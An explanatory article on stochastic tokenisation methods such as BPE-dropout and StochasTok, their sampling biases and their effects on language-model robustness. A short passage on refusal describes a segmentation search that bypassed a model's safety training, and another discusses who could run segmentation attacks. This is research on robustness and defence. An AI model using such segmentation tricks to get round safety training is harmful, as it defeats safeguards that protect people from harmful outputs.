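# BPE-dropout and other random tokenisation: effects on the robustness of language models

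## How text becomes tokens, and why one text has many token sequences

BPE-dropout is a method of training language models on text that has been split into pieces at random. A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model treats as single units. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenisers split the same text the same way every time, so a word may appear a million times in training as only one of the many token sequences that spell it. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) argued that this may keep a model from learning how words are composed and from coping with words that are split differently, and they proposed varying the splits during training. Other researchers have since devised other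 random schemes, and all such schemes are called stochastic tokenisation. Whether this training makes a model more robust depends a good deal on what "robust" means, and distinguishing the possible meanings requires knowing how a tokeniser works.

### Byte-pair encoding

In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) define a tokeniser as a vocabulary, an encoding function and a decoding function. The vocabulary is the fixed list of pieces that can serve as tokens. The encoding function turns text into tokens, and the decoding function joins tokens back into text. A segmentation of a string is one way of cutting it into tokens from the vocabulary. Every string has at least one segmentation, because the vocabulary includes every single character (or every byte, the unit in which computers store characters).

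Most tokenisers now in use rely on either UnigramLM or byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to Yavuz and colleagues. UnigramLM starts with an oversized vocabulary, prunes it, and then picks the most probable segmentation, scoring each token only by its own frequency. BPE instead builds larger tokens from characters. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-2 to GPT-4o, the first three generations of Llama, the early Claude models and Gemma as models that use BPE.

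BPE first learns a ranked list of merges from a body of text. It splits every word into characters, then repeatedly counts all adjacent pairs and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. For example, a toy text might contain twelve words: "low" five times, "lot" and "log" twice each, and "now", "cow" and "row" once each. Three rounds of merging go as follows.

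| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | Next most frequent | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 9 | o + w (8) | lo |
| 2 | lo + w | 5 | o + w (3) | low |
| 3 | o + w | 3 | lo + t, lo + g (2 each) | ow |

The count for o + w falls from 8 to 3 after the first round because the "o" in every "low" is now part of "lo". Each merge shortens the text by one token for each occurrence of the pair, which is why Yavuz and colleagues describe BPE as a greedy search for compression. In this example, the merges reduce 36 characters to 19 tokens.

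To tokenise new text, BPE splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in order of rank. For "low", it starts from `l|o|w`, where the bar marks a cut. Two merges are available, l + o (rank 1) and o + w (rank 3). BPE applies l + o first, which gives `lo|w` and rules out o + w, since the "o" is now part of "lo". It then applies lo + w (rank 2), which gives the single token `low`. If l + o had been blocked at the start, o + w would have produced `l|ow`, and the process would have stopped there because the list has no merge of l with ow. BPE-dropout blocks merges at random, so it can split the same word in different ways.

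The ranking matters because the vocabulary alone does not determine where a text is split. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) compares three encoders on the word "quantize", all with the same vocabulary. Standard BPE with its merge list returns `qu|an|tize`. An encoder that always takes the longest matching piece from the left returns `quanti|z|e`, and one that uses the fewest tokens possible returns `quant|ize`. BPE's splits can look odd. Vieira and colleagues note that GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into `T|hing`, although `Th` and `ing` are both in its vocabulary. It also splits the non-word "Thinging" into three tokens when two would be enough.

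### One canonical segmentation and many others

The canonical segmentation of a string is the token sequence that the standard tokeniser returns for it. Any other token sequence that spells the same string is non-canonical. One can check whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it into text, encoding that text again, and comparing the result with the original sequence. For example, `lo|w` decodes to "low", which encodes to the single token `low`, so `lo|w` is non-canonical.

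With the vocabulary from the toy text, the word "low" has four segmentations:

- `low`, the canonical one
- `lo|w`
- `l|ow`
- `l|o|w`

A three-letter string can have at most four segmentations. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap is either cut or not, which makes 2^(n−1) combinations. The string "low" has all four because every piece they require is a token. Usually some pieces are missing from the vocabulary. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) gives the example of "dog" with the vocabulary d, o, g, do and og. This vocabulary allows three segmentations but not the fourth, because the whole word is not a token.

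The gap between the number of ways to cut a text and the number a vocabulary permits widens with the text's length. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "revolution" with a vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". Ten letters can be cut in up to 512 ways, but this vocabulary permits nine: the whole word, and eight sequences that use either the piece or its single letters for each of "re", "ol" and "ution" (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of pieces or more and permits many more than nine sequences, though still far fewer than the maximum for most long strings. For a tokeniser that starts from bytes, the maximum depends on the number of bytes, so an accented letter counts more than once.

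The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of a text, because the choices in one word multiply with those in the next. If "low" has four segmentations, ten occurrences of it have 4^10, or about a million. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Foundations of Tokenization* that the number is still finite as long as no token decodes to an empty string, because a token sequence then cannot be longer than the text it spells, and there are only finitely many sequences up to that length.

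Ordinary training data contain only canonical segmentations. A model nevertheless gives every token sequence some probability, because the function that produces its output probabilities cannot return exactly zero. The model therefore spreads the probability of one text over several token sequences, although its training text had only one. Gastaldi and colleagues call this spurious ambiguity. The canonical sequence is not always the most probable. For one short encyclopaedia passage full of irregular spacing, Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the canonical segmentation 2.7% of the passage's probability and ranked three others above it. Stochastic tokenisation introduces ambiguity on purpose by letting the encoder return different sequences for the same text, all of which the decoder maps back to that text.

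### Recut strings, changed strings and unfinished tokens

Work on tokenisation and robustness deals with three situations that are easy to run together.

In the first kind of variation, the characters stay the same but the token boundaries change, so a model receives `lo|w` or `l|ow` where it would normally receive `low`. This is a non-canonical segmentation in the strict sense, and it is the variation that stochastic tokenisation produces in training.

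A misspelling or a stray space changes the string. The toy tokeniser turns "lwo" into `l|w|o`, because no merge fits, and "lo w" into `lo`, a space and `w`. Both sequences look as broken up as a recut "low", but each is the canonical segmentation of what somebody typed. These errors lose information about the original letters or their order, whereas recutting keeps every character in place. A model may still process the two cases similarly. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models treat non-canonical segmentations as text with spelling mistakes. That similarity is a reason to test whether training on random cuts also helps with typing errors, but it doesn't show that it does, so it matters which of the two a paper tested when it reports robustness to "noise".

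The last situation arises when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. Suppose a user types "lo" and wants the model to complete it as "low". The tokeniser returns `lo`. But in the toy text the token `lo` only appears before "t" or "g", because "low" is always one token, so the model has learned that "w" does not come next. The prompt and the continuation "w" are each canonical, but together they make `lo|w`, which is not. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Are you going to finish that?*, using a small Llama model and the prompt "natural language processin". The model assigned the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of 0.002. It assigned the full phrase a probability about thirty million times lower when the phrase was split at the end of the prompt than in its canonical segmentation.

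In English, a prompt can usually avoid ending inside a token, because BPE tokens normally do not run across a space, so a prompt that ends with a whole word ends at a token boundary. The problem is common in Chinese text and program code. Across seven tokenisers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token. For six of the seven, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks in program code also fell inside a token. When they asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied a beginning that ended inside a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better.

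The remedies for this problem are applied at inference and don't change training. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model regenerate those characters as part of its answer. This can fail when removing one token is not enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 continues the prompt "Hello, worl" to form "worlwide", and removing one token does not fix the error. Exact methods consider all token sequences that could cover the prompt, and the one that Xu and colleagues tested restored accuracy on the repetition task to 100%.

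### Who chooses the segmentation

People who use a language model normally supply text. The service applies its own tokeniser, so the prompt reaches the model in its canonical segmentation. A user cannot specify the split `l|ow`, because any mark used to show the cut, such as a hyphen or a space, becomes part of the string and changes it. An ordinary user can produce a non-canonical sequence only by ending a prompt inside a token, so that the model's added text begins where the canonical segmentation has no boundary.

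Choosing a segmentation freely requires direct control of the token sequence. Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machine has this control, and so does a company that operates a model as a service. Its customers would have it too if the service accepted lists of token numbers instead of text. Sawada and Goyal also raise the possibility that a malicious insider could tamper with the merge list, which would change how every user's text is split into tokens without changing the text itself.

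An outsider cannot carry out an attack by segmentation on a service that accepts only text, because they cannot choose the token sequence. Anyone can do so on a model with published weights, but they could also retrain that model or edit its weights. Operators can use their control of the tokens to defend a model, by replacing the canonical segmentation of incoming prompts with another one, which is known as retokenisation.

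### Average case, worst case and refusal

Average-case robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when segmentations are drawn at random. Steger and colleagues measure it on 500 multiple-choice questions by drawing ten segmentations of each and reporting the share of the 5,000 answers that are correct. This share depends on the random scheme as well as the model. Suppose a model answers a question about "low" correctly when the word is segmented as `low`, `lo|w` or `l|ow`, but wrongly when it is segmented as `l|o|w`. If all four segmentations are equally likely, the model averages 75%. Under a scheme that never splits the word into single letters, it scores 100%.

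Worst-case robustness is how well a model keeps its performance on the most damaging segmentation that a search finds. The model in this example scores zero because it fails on one of the four segmentations. A long question has too many segmentations to try them all, so Steger and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from the canonical segmentation and examines all segmentations a small edit away. It then moves to the one that most favours a wrong answer over the right one, and repeats this until no nearby segmentation does more damage or it reaches a step limit.

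The two measures can differ greatly. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using only canonical segmentations. It answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly in their canonical form and about 64% when the segmentation was drawn at random. Under the search, its accuracy fell to 6.1%. A high average is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. If, for every question, one segmentation in a thousand misleads a model, its average accuracy is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. A model that answers correctly under every segmentation also does so on average, but a greedy search can miss the most damaging segmentation. A good result under the search shows only that this search, with this many steps, failed to find a damaging one.

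A model refuses when it declines a request that it was trained to decline, such as a request for help with a crime. Accuracy tests do not measure refusal. A model that understands recut text perfectly may also understand a recut harmful request and comply, which makes it robust by the first two measures but not the third. If recut text confuses a model, it may answer a harmful request with gibberish, which does not help the person asking but is not a refusal either. Refusal can be measured in the average case, using random cuts, or in the worst case, using a search for a segmentation that gets an answer. Steger and colleagues cite earlier work by Geh and colleagues in which such a search bypassed a model's safety training without changing the wording of the request. The experiments by Steger and colleagues use only questions with a known right answer, so the accuracy improvements they report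 are not evidence about refusal.

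## The algorithms that randomise segmentation

Stochastic tokenisation alters the tokeniser's encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. The encoder draws a new segmentation each time a sentence comes up in training, so the model might receive `low` on one pass through the data and `l|ow` on the next. Several of the methods work with only one kind of tokeniser, because they relax the rule which that tokeniser uses to find its canonical segmentation.

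### Sampling from a unigram language model

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the technique of the same name, which trains machine translation models on randomly drawn segmentations to improve generalisation. BPE was unsuitable because it returns one segmentation and gives no probabilities for the others. Kudo therefore designed UnigramLM, which stores a probability for every token and scores a segmentation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

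UnigramLM also uses these probabilities to prune its oversized starting vocabulary. In each round, it re-estimates them and calculates how much removing each token would lower the probability of the training text. It then keeps the roughly 80% of tokens with the largest effect, along with all single characters.

Suppose UnigramLM has the toy vocabulary from the previous section and assigns "low", "lo", "l" and "o" a probability of 0.1 each, "w" 0.2 and "ow" 0.05. The word "low" then has four segmentations, with the scores below. The last three columns show the chance of drawing each segmentation for different values of a setting called α.

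| Tokens | Score | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.1 | 78.7% | 55.2% | 30.6% |
| lo, w | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 15.7% | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| l, ow | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| l, o, w | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 20.7% |

The sampler raises each segmentation's score to the power α and divides by the sum of the raised scores, so a small α makes the probabilities more equal and a large α favours the top segmentation. A second setting, *l*, limits the draw to the *l* best-scoring segmentations. With *l* = 2 and α = 0.1, the sampler returns `low` 54% of the time and `lo|w` 46% of the time, and never returns the other two segmentations.

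With no limit on *l*, the sampler draws from every segmentation the vocabulary permits. A sentence has too many to list, so Kudo uses a two-pass method called forward filtering and backward sampling. The forward pass moves left to right and sums the scores of all segmentations of each prefix of the string. With α = 1, the total is 0.1 for "l". For "lo" it is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, because "lo" can be one token or two. For "low" it is 0.127, the sum of the four scores in the table.

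The backward pass then picks tokens starting from the end of the word. The last token is "low" with probability 0.1/0.127, "ow" with probability 0.005/0.127, or "w" with probability 0.022/0.127. If it is "w", the sampler then segments "lo", choosing the single token "lo" with probability 0.1/0.11. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 15.7% for `lo|w`, as in the table, but the sampler never had to list the four segmentations. For other values of α, the only change is to raise each token's probability to the power α before the forward pass.

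Subword regularisation keeps the ordinary training procedure but slightly changes its objective. Let x and y be segmentations of a source sentence and its translation. Standard training maximises log P(y | x) for one fixed pair, while subword regularisation maximises the average of log P(y | x) over random x and y. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for long sentences, so Kudo draws one x and one y for each update and relies on the large number of updates to approximate it. Randomising the output side as well is safe because y still spells the correct translation, whereas noise that reorders or deletes words would corrupt it.

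After training, the model can translate only the best-scoring segmentation of the input. Kudo also describes a slower option, in which the model translates several of the best segmentations and keeps the translation with the highest length-adjusted score.

### Dropping merges from BPE

Provilkov and colleagues wanted the same kind of variation without replacing BPE by a separately trained tokeniser. Their method, BPE-dropout, keeps BPE's vocabulary and its ranked list of merges and adds one random step. For each word it does the following:

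1. Split the word into characters.
2. List every learned merge that fits two adjacent tokens.
3. Remove each merge from this list with probability p. If the same merge fits in two places in the word, decide separately for each place.
4. Apply the highest-ranked merge still on the list and return to step 2. If the list is empty, stop.

At p = 0.1, "low" starts as `l|o|w`, and two merges fit: l + o and o + w.

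- With probability 0.9, l + o survives. BPE-dropout applies it whatever happens to o + w, because l + o ranks higher. This gives `lo|w`, where only lo + w fits. That merge survives with probability 0.9, which gives `low` a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Otherwise the process stops at `lo|w`, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- With probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, l + o drops out and o + w survives. This gives `l|ow`, where no merge fits.
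- With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, both merges drop out and the word stays as `l|o|w`.

At p = 0, BPE-dropout drops no merges and produces the standard BPE segmentation, while at p = 1 it drops every merge in the first round and leaves the word as single characters.

A merge that drops out in one round can return in the next, because the algorithm makes a new list in step 2 of every round. The process ends early only if every available merge drops out in the same round. With five available merges and p = 0.1, the chance of this is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Longer words therefore tend to end up as fairly large pieces. Provilkov and colleagues illustrate this with "unrelated", which standard BPE merges into a single token. Their three runs with dropout end at `u|n|relate|d`, `un|rel|ated` and `un|relat|ed`.

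Provilkov et al. usually train with p = 0.1 and set p to 0 at inference, so the model in use receives ordinary BPE segmentation. This limits how high p can go in training, because a high p reduces the training text almost entirely to single characters, and in their tests models trained this way could not translate canonically segmented sentences at all. Of the values they tried, 0.1 gave the best translations, and it makes sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens. For Chinese and Japanese, they needed p = 0.6 to get the same increase. This is probably because segmentation stops only when all the available merges drop out at once. They tokenised these languages almost from raw sentences, without word boundaries, so many more merges are available at each step and they rarely all drop out together.

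The same value of p can therefore produce different amounts of cutting. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout 50,000 times to a fifteen-word phrase with the Llama 3 tokeniser and counted the extra cuts. The average was 0.75 at p = 0.1, 3.0 at p = 0.25, 22.4 at p = 0.5 and 53.1 at p = 0.75. At p = 0.1 the phrase grew by at most 5%, compared with the 25% that Provilkov and colleagues measured with their own tokenisers. Single draws also varied widely, ranging from 6 to 44 extra cuts at p = 0.5. Anyone who wants a particular amount of variation has to find the right p by testing each tokeniser and kind of text.

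BPE-dropout can also produce tokens that are missing from the model's vocabulary. Some BPE tokenisers delete a token from the vocabulary if it no longer occurs in the training text after all the merges. If the toy text contained no "lot" or "log", every "lo" would be merged into "low", and such a tokeniser would delete "lo". Dropping a merge could then produce `lo|w`, with "lo" unknown. In one English dataset, Provilkov and colleagues found that unknown tokens made up about 0.6% of the text with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.09% with one of 4,000. Adding the missing tokens to the vocabulary did not change translation quality in their preliminary experiments, so they left the unknown tokens in the text.

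### Dropping matches from WordPiece

WordPiece, the tokeniser of the BERT language model, encodes text by longest match rather than by ranked merges. It takes the longest token that matches the beginning of a word, then repeats this on what is left. With the vocabulary a, b, c, d, abc and bcd, it always cuts "abcd" into `abc|d`, never `a|bcd`.

*MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) randomises this search. At each position, the method ignores each matching token with probability q and takes the longest match that remains. It never ignores single characters, so every known word still has a segmentation. If it ignores "abc", it takes "a" and continues from "b", where it may find "bcd" and return `a|bcd`. At q = 0 the result is standard WordPiece, and at q = 1 the method splits every known word into single characters.

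With the toy vocabulary and q = 0.1, the method returns `low` with probability 0.9, because a single successful match covers the whole word. It returns `lo|w` with probability 0.09. It returns `l|ow` only if it ignores both "low" and "lo" and then accepts "ow", which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The remaining 0.001 is the probability of `l|o|w`. BPE-dropout with p = 0.1 is ten times as likely to return `l|ow`.

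Hiraoka designed MaxMatch-Dropout for fine-tuning pretrained BERT models on random segmentations. Neither BPE-dropout nor unigram sampling allowed this, because BERT uses a WordPiece vocabulary. The dropout rate q, like p in BPE-dropout, controls the number of cuts only indirectly.

### Splitting canonical tokens

BPE-dropout builds tokens up from characters and may leave the work unfinished. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, went in the opposite direction and broke finished tokens apart. Their method, StochasTok, has a preparatory step in which it goes through the vocabulary and lists, for each token, every way to cut it into two other tokens. In the toy vocabulary, "low" can become `lo|w` or `l|ow`, "lo" can become `l|o`, and "ow" can become `o|w`. StochasTok then treats each text as follows:

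1. Tokenise the text in the standard way.
2. Pick one token at random. If the list contains pairs for it, replace it with one of them, chosen at random. If not, leave it alone.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, equal to α times the number of canonical tokens.

Steger and colleagues call this parameter α, but it is unrelated to the α in UnigramLM sampling. Sims and colleagues call it p or the expansion proportion and set it to 0.1 by default. For a text of ten `low` tokens, α = 0.1 means one step, which splits one of the ten into `lo|w` or `l|ow` with equal probability. With α = 1 there are ten steps. The pieces of a split token go back into the sequence, so StochasTok may pick them again and reach `l|o|w`, while other tokens stay whole. Steps that pick a single letter or a punctuation mark do nothing, so the number of splits can be less than α times the number of tokens but, apart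 from rounding, never more.

StochasTok needs only the base tokeniser's vocabulary, so it works with BPE, UnigramLM and WordPiece. It also takes little compute, because a developer can tokenise a dataset once and then split the stored tokens as often as required. BPE-dropout has to start again from characters for each new segmentation, and Sims and colleagues say that fast software for running it with an existing tokeniser's merge list is not readily available.

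Their claim that BPE-dropout is hard to apply to existing models because it changes the vocabulary is less convincing, since it holds only for tokenisers that delete intermediate tokens, and many keep them. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models with BPE-dropout, and Zheng and colleagues used it with p from 0.1 to 0.9 to produce test prompts for models that had not been trained with it.

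StochasTok is simple, but it can only add cuts, not remove them. For example, every segmentation it derives from GPT-2's `T|hing` has a cut after the "T". BPE-dropout can produce `Th|ing` if it drops the merges that would attach the "h" to the letters after it. StochasTok also misses some segmentations that keep all the canonical cuts, because it only splits tokens in two, and the segmentations it can produce are not equally likely.

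### Uniform sampling by counting

One way to avoid uneven probabilities is to sample uniformly from all the segmentations of a string. Choosing each next token at random from those that fit does not do this. For "low", the first token could be "low", "lo" or "l". If each had a one-third chance, `low` and `lo|w` would each come up a third of the time, but `l|ow` and `l|o|w` would each come up only a sixth of the time.

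The solution is to count first. Starting from the end of the string, the algorithm works out how many segmentations each remaining part has:

- "w" has one.
- "ow" has two: the token "ow", or "o" followed by the one segmentation of "w".
- "low" has four: one that starts with "low", one that starts with "lo", and two that start with "l".

It then reads the string from left to right and picks each token with probability proportional to the number of ways to segment the rest of the string. It starts with "l" half the time and with "lo" or "low" a quarter of the time each. After "l", it picks "ow" or "o" with equal probability. Each of the four segmentations therefore has a probability of one quarter.

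Uniform sampling is the limit of Kudo's method of sampling from UnigramLM as α falls to zero, with no restriction on *l*. Every token's probability raised to the power α becomes 1, and the sums in the forward pass become counts. Uniform sampling therefore needs no token probabilities and works with any vocabulary. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024) showed in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* that BPE-dropout and MaxMatch-Dropout favour some segmentations over others, and gave an algorithm for sampling uniformly.

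Uniform sampling cuts text into many pieces and has no setting to control how many. Steger and colleagues point out that if every possible piece were in the vocabulary, it would be the same as tossing a fair coin at each gap between letters to decide whether to cut. A ten-letter token would then receive 4.5 cuts on average. The resulting long sequences take more compute to train on, so Steger and colleagues developed two methods that sample uniformly but control the number of cuts.

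### StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K

StochasTok-Uni distributes splits in the same way as StochasTok, but it first decides how many splits each canonical token will receive. In StochasTok, a token that has already been split is more likely to be split again, because the next step can select either of its two pieces. If every piece can be split further, all ways of sharing out the splits are equally probable. For example, two splits among three tokens can go to the same token in three ways and to two different tokens in three ways, and each of these six outcomes has a probability of one sixth. StochasTok-Uni draws the number of splits for each token directly from this distribution.

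For each token it then draws uniformly from all segmentations with the required number of pieces. If "low" is split once, `lo|w` and `l|ow` are equally likely. If it is split twice, only `l|o|w` is possible. To make the draw, Steger and colleagues build a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is one segmentation, and remove the paths of the wrong length. They then walk down the tree, choosing each branch in proportion to the number of leaves below it. The tree can double in size with each extra letter, but it stays manageable because it covers only one token.

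Zheng and colleagues used a similar scheme to test existing models. They drew uniformly from all segmentations finer than the canonical one, without fixing the number of splits.

Uniform-K treats the whole input as one string and can therefore move canonical boundaries as well as add new ones. It draws uniformly from all segmentations at edit distance k from the canonical one. This distance counts the tokens inserted to turn the canonical segmentation into the new one, while deletions are free. For example, `lo|w` is at distance 2 from `low`, and `l|o|w` is at distance 3. In the text "low low", with the space as a separate token, k = 2 allows four segmentations, because either word can become `lo|w` or `l|ow`, and Uniform-K gives each a probability of one quarter. Steger and colleagues choose k so that the total amount of cutting matches StochasTok's.

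Uniform-K uses a graph, devised by Geh and colleagues, because a tree of all segmentations of a whole question would be far too large. The graph stores each shared ending once, much as the counting method needs only one count for "ow" however the text before it is cut. The computation needed to build the graph grows at most in proportion to the vocabulary size times the square of the text's length. For uniform sampling without a fixed k, it grows only in proportion to the vocabulary size times the length.

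Steger and colleagues print samples from all four methods for the same question, with the Llama 3 tokeniser and α = 1 where it applies. The words "shortest", "strings" and "energy", each a single token in the canonical segmentation, came out as follows:

- StochasTok: `shortest`, `string|s`, `e|n|ergy`
- StochasTok-Uni: `shortest`, `strings`, `ener|gy`
- Uniform-K: `s|hort|est`, `s|t|r|i|n|gs`, `energy`
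- Uniform sampling: `s|ho|r|t|e|st`, `s|t|ring|s`, `e|n|er|g|y`

None of the methods slows a model at inference if its input has the canonical segmentation. The overheads in the table arise in training, where each additional split also lengthens the token sequence.

| Method | Tokeniser it needs | What the setting controls | Can it cross canonical boundaries? | Cost of drawing segmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
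| Kudo's sampler | UnigramLM | *l*: number of candidates; α: evenness of the draw | Yes | Requires a trained UnigramLM and a search or two passes over each sentence |
| BPE-dropout | BPE, with its merge list | p: chance of dropping each merge | Yes | Encodes from characters again for every draw |
| MaxMatch-Dropout | WordPiece or another longest-match tokeniser | q: chance of ignoring each match | Yes | Repeats the longest-match search for every draw |
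| StochasTok | Any | α: attempted splits per canonical token | No | Very low: tokenises once, then splits stored tokens |
| StochasTok-Uni | Any | α: splits per canonical token | No | Exponential in the length of a single token, so manageable |
| Uniform-K | Any | k: edit distance from the canonical segmentation | Yes | At most the square of the text's length times the vocabulary size |
| Uniform sampling | Any | No setting | Yes | Text length times vocabulary size, and much longer training sequences |

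## Which token sequences the algorithms produce, and how often

Two methods that can both return `l|ow` give a model very different training if one returns it in a quarter of its draws and the other in one draw out of a thousand. Researchers can work out what each method returns, and how often, without training a model.

### Longer sequences and more fragments

At its usual setting, BPE-dropout makes training sentences about a quarter longer in tokens. Provilkov and colleagues found that training a translation model on such text barely slows its output, although the model would be slower if it learned to write in smaller pieces, because it generates one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000, their model trained with BPE-dropout took 1.03 times as long to translate a test set as the model trained with plain BPE. They attribute the small difference to beam search, which keeps the few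 most probable partial translations at each step and so favours frequent tokens. Random sampling follows the training text more closely, so the result may not carry over to systems that sample their output, if their training also randomised the tokenisation of the output side.

The longer sequences contain fragments that plain BPE rarely leaves as separate tokens. Provilkov and colleagues measure this with the token-to-substring ratio. For each token in the vocabulary, they divide the number of times it appears as a separate token in the segmented text by the number of times its character string occurs in the text, including inside larger tokens. In the toy text, "ow" occurs eight times, five times in "low" and once each in "now", "cow" and "row". BPE merges every "low" into one token, so "ow" is a separate token only three times, and its ratio is 3/8.

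For most common fragments in real text, the ratio under plain BPE is close to zero. A fragment is usually common because it occurs in common words, and BPE gives those words their own tokens. The fragment therefore appears as a separate token mainly in rarer words, where the model gets few examples of it. Provilkov and colleagues plotted the ratio for the most frequent tenth of substrings with a vocabulary of 32,000 and found that BPE-dropout moved the distribution clearly away from zero. In the toy word "low", plain BPE never leaves "ow" as a separate token, while BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 does so 9% of the time.

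### What the dropout rate controls

The table shows how the number of cuts depends on p. It gives the full counts from a test in which Steger and colleagues repeatedly segmented one phrase with BPE-dropout. The last column assumes the phrase has 19 canonical tokens (fifteen words, three commas and a possessive ending).

| p | Mean extra cuts | Standard deviation | Fewest | Most | Mean length relative to canonical |
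|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 | 6 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 3.01 | 1.89 | 0 | 14 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 22.41 | 4.62 | 6 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 53.06 | 6.13 | 29 | 78 | 3.8 |

Doubling p from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the number of cuts by more than seven. The main reason is that BPE-dropout stops early only if all available merges drop out together. With three merges available, the chance of this is p³, or 1.6% at p = 0.25 and 12.5% at p = 0.5. Lengthening this phrase by a quarter would require a p somewhat above 0.25.

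The share of words whose segmentation changes is also hard to infer from p. Bauwens, Kaczér and de Lhoneux (2025) found in *GRaMPa* that BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 gave about 11% of words a non-canonical segmentation, and that changing half of the words required a p of about 0.37.

### Sampling bias

A method has a sampling bias if it returns some segmentations of a string more often than others. BPE-dropout happens to have no such bias for the toy word "low" at p = 0.5, because each of the four segmentations depends on two merges surviving or dropping out and so has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

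Most words have no such rate. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki prove this for one small case in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*. They use the word "abbc", which has five segmentations under a tokeniser with the merges a + b, b + b and b + c, ranked in that order, and no tokens longer than two characters.

| Tokens | Probability | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, bc | (1 − p)²(1 + p²) | 81.8% | 31.3% |
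| ab, b, c | p(1 − p) | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| a, bb, c | p(1 − p) | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| a, b, b, c | p³ | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| a, b, bc | p³(1 − p) | 0.09% | 6.3% |

A uniform draw would give each of the five segmentations a probability of 1/5. The probability of `a|b|b|c` is p³, which equals 1/5 only when p is about 0.585, but `a|bb|c` then has a probability of about 0.243, so no value of p makes all five equally likely.

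Two formulas in the table differ from those in the published proof, which gives p²(1 − p) for `a|b|bc` and (1 − p)² for `ab|bc`. The proof omits the possibility that a merge dropped in one round is applied in a later one. If b + c is the only merge not dropped in the first round, a + b is considered again in the next and is usually applied, which turns `a|b|bc` into `ab|bc`. The conclusion holds with either set of formulas.

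MaxMatch-Dropout cannot sample segmentations uniformly, even for a word as short as "low". It returns the whole word with probability 1 − q and `lo|w` with probability q(1 − q), so the whole word is always 1/q times as likely as `lo|w`.

Cognetta and colleagues also sampled real English words with both methods. The table shows four words that each tokeniser normally keeps whole. The two tokenisers have separately trained vocabularies.

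| Word | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1: whole | Most frequent alternative | MaxMatch-Dropout, q = 0.3: whole | Most frequent alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| something | 96.50% | some, thing (1.60%) | 69.85% | somet, hing (14.79%) |
| started | 97.56% | star, ted (2.15%) | 69.97% | start, ed (14.88%) |
| different | 82.44% | dif, fe, rent (8.74%) | 69.95% | differ, ent (14.74%) |
| percent | 73.54% | per, c, ent (8.83%) | 69.93% | perce, nt (14.61%) |

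The figures for MaxMatch-Dropout barely change from word to word because they depend only on q. The method accepts the whole word with probability 0.7. It produces the most frequent alternative by ignoring the whole word, accepting the longest remaining match and then accepting the rest, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The method therefore tends to produce a long first piece, whether or not the split makes linguistic sense.

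How BPE-dropout splits a word, and how often, depends on how the merge list builds that word. The tokenisation of "percent" changes in about a quarter of draws, and that of "started" in about one in forty. BPE-dropout produces few alternatives, and they are often not the splits a linguist would choose. For "started", it returned `star|ted` about thirty times as often as `start|ed`. For "something", 99.6% of draws were the whole word, `some|thing` or `so|met|hing`. A higher p adds variety but does not remove the bias. Steger and colleagues found that at p = 0.5, BPE-dropout sampled the tokenisations of "revolution" far from evenly, although the same rate gives a more even spread for "low".

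StochasTok has a bias of a different kind. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "slow" and "sl", and StochasTok takes two steps on the token `slow`. The first step gives `sl|ow` or `s|low`, with equal probability. The second step picks one of the two pieces and splits it if it can:

- From `sl|ow`, it reaches `s|l|ow` or `sl|o|w`, each with an overall probability of 1/4.
- From `s|low`, it picks "s" half the time and changes nothing. Otherwise it splits "low" in one of two ways and reaches `s|lo|w` or `s|l|ow`, each with an overall probability of 1/8.

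Of the draws that end in three pieces, half are `s|l|ow`, a third are `sl|o|w` and a sixth are `s|lo|w`. These shares differ partly because "low" has two possible splits, which share its probability, while "ow" has only one. Steger and colleagues describe this as a bias towards segmentations built from pieces with fewer alternative splits. `s|l|ow` is also more frequent because StochasTok can reach it by two routes.

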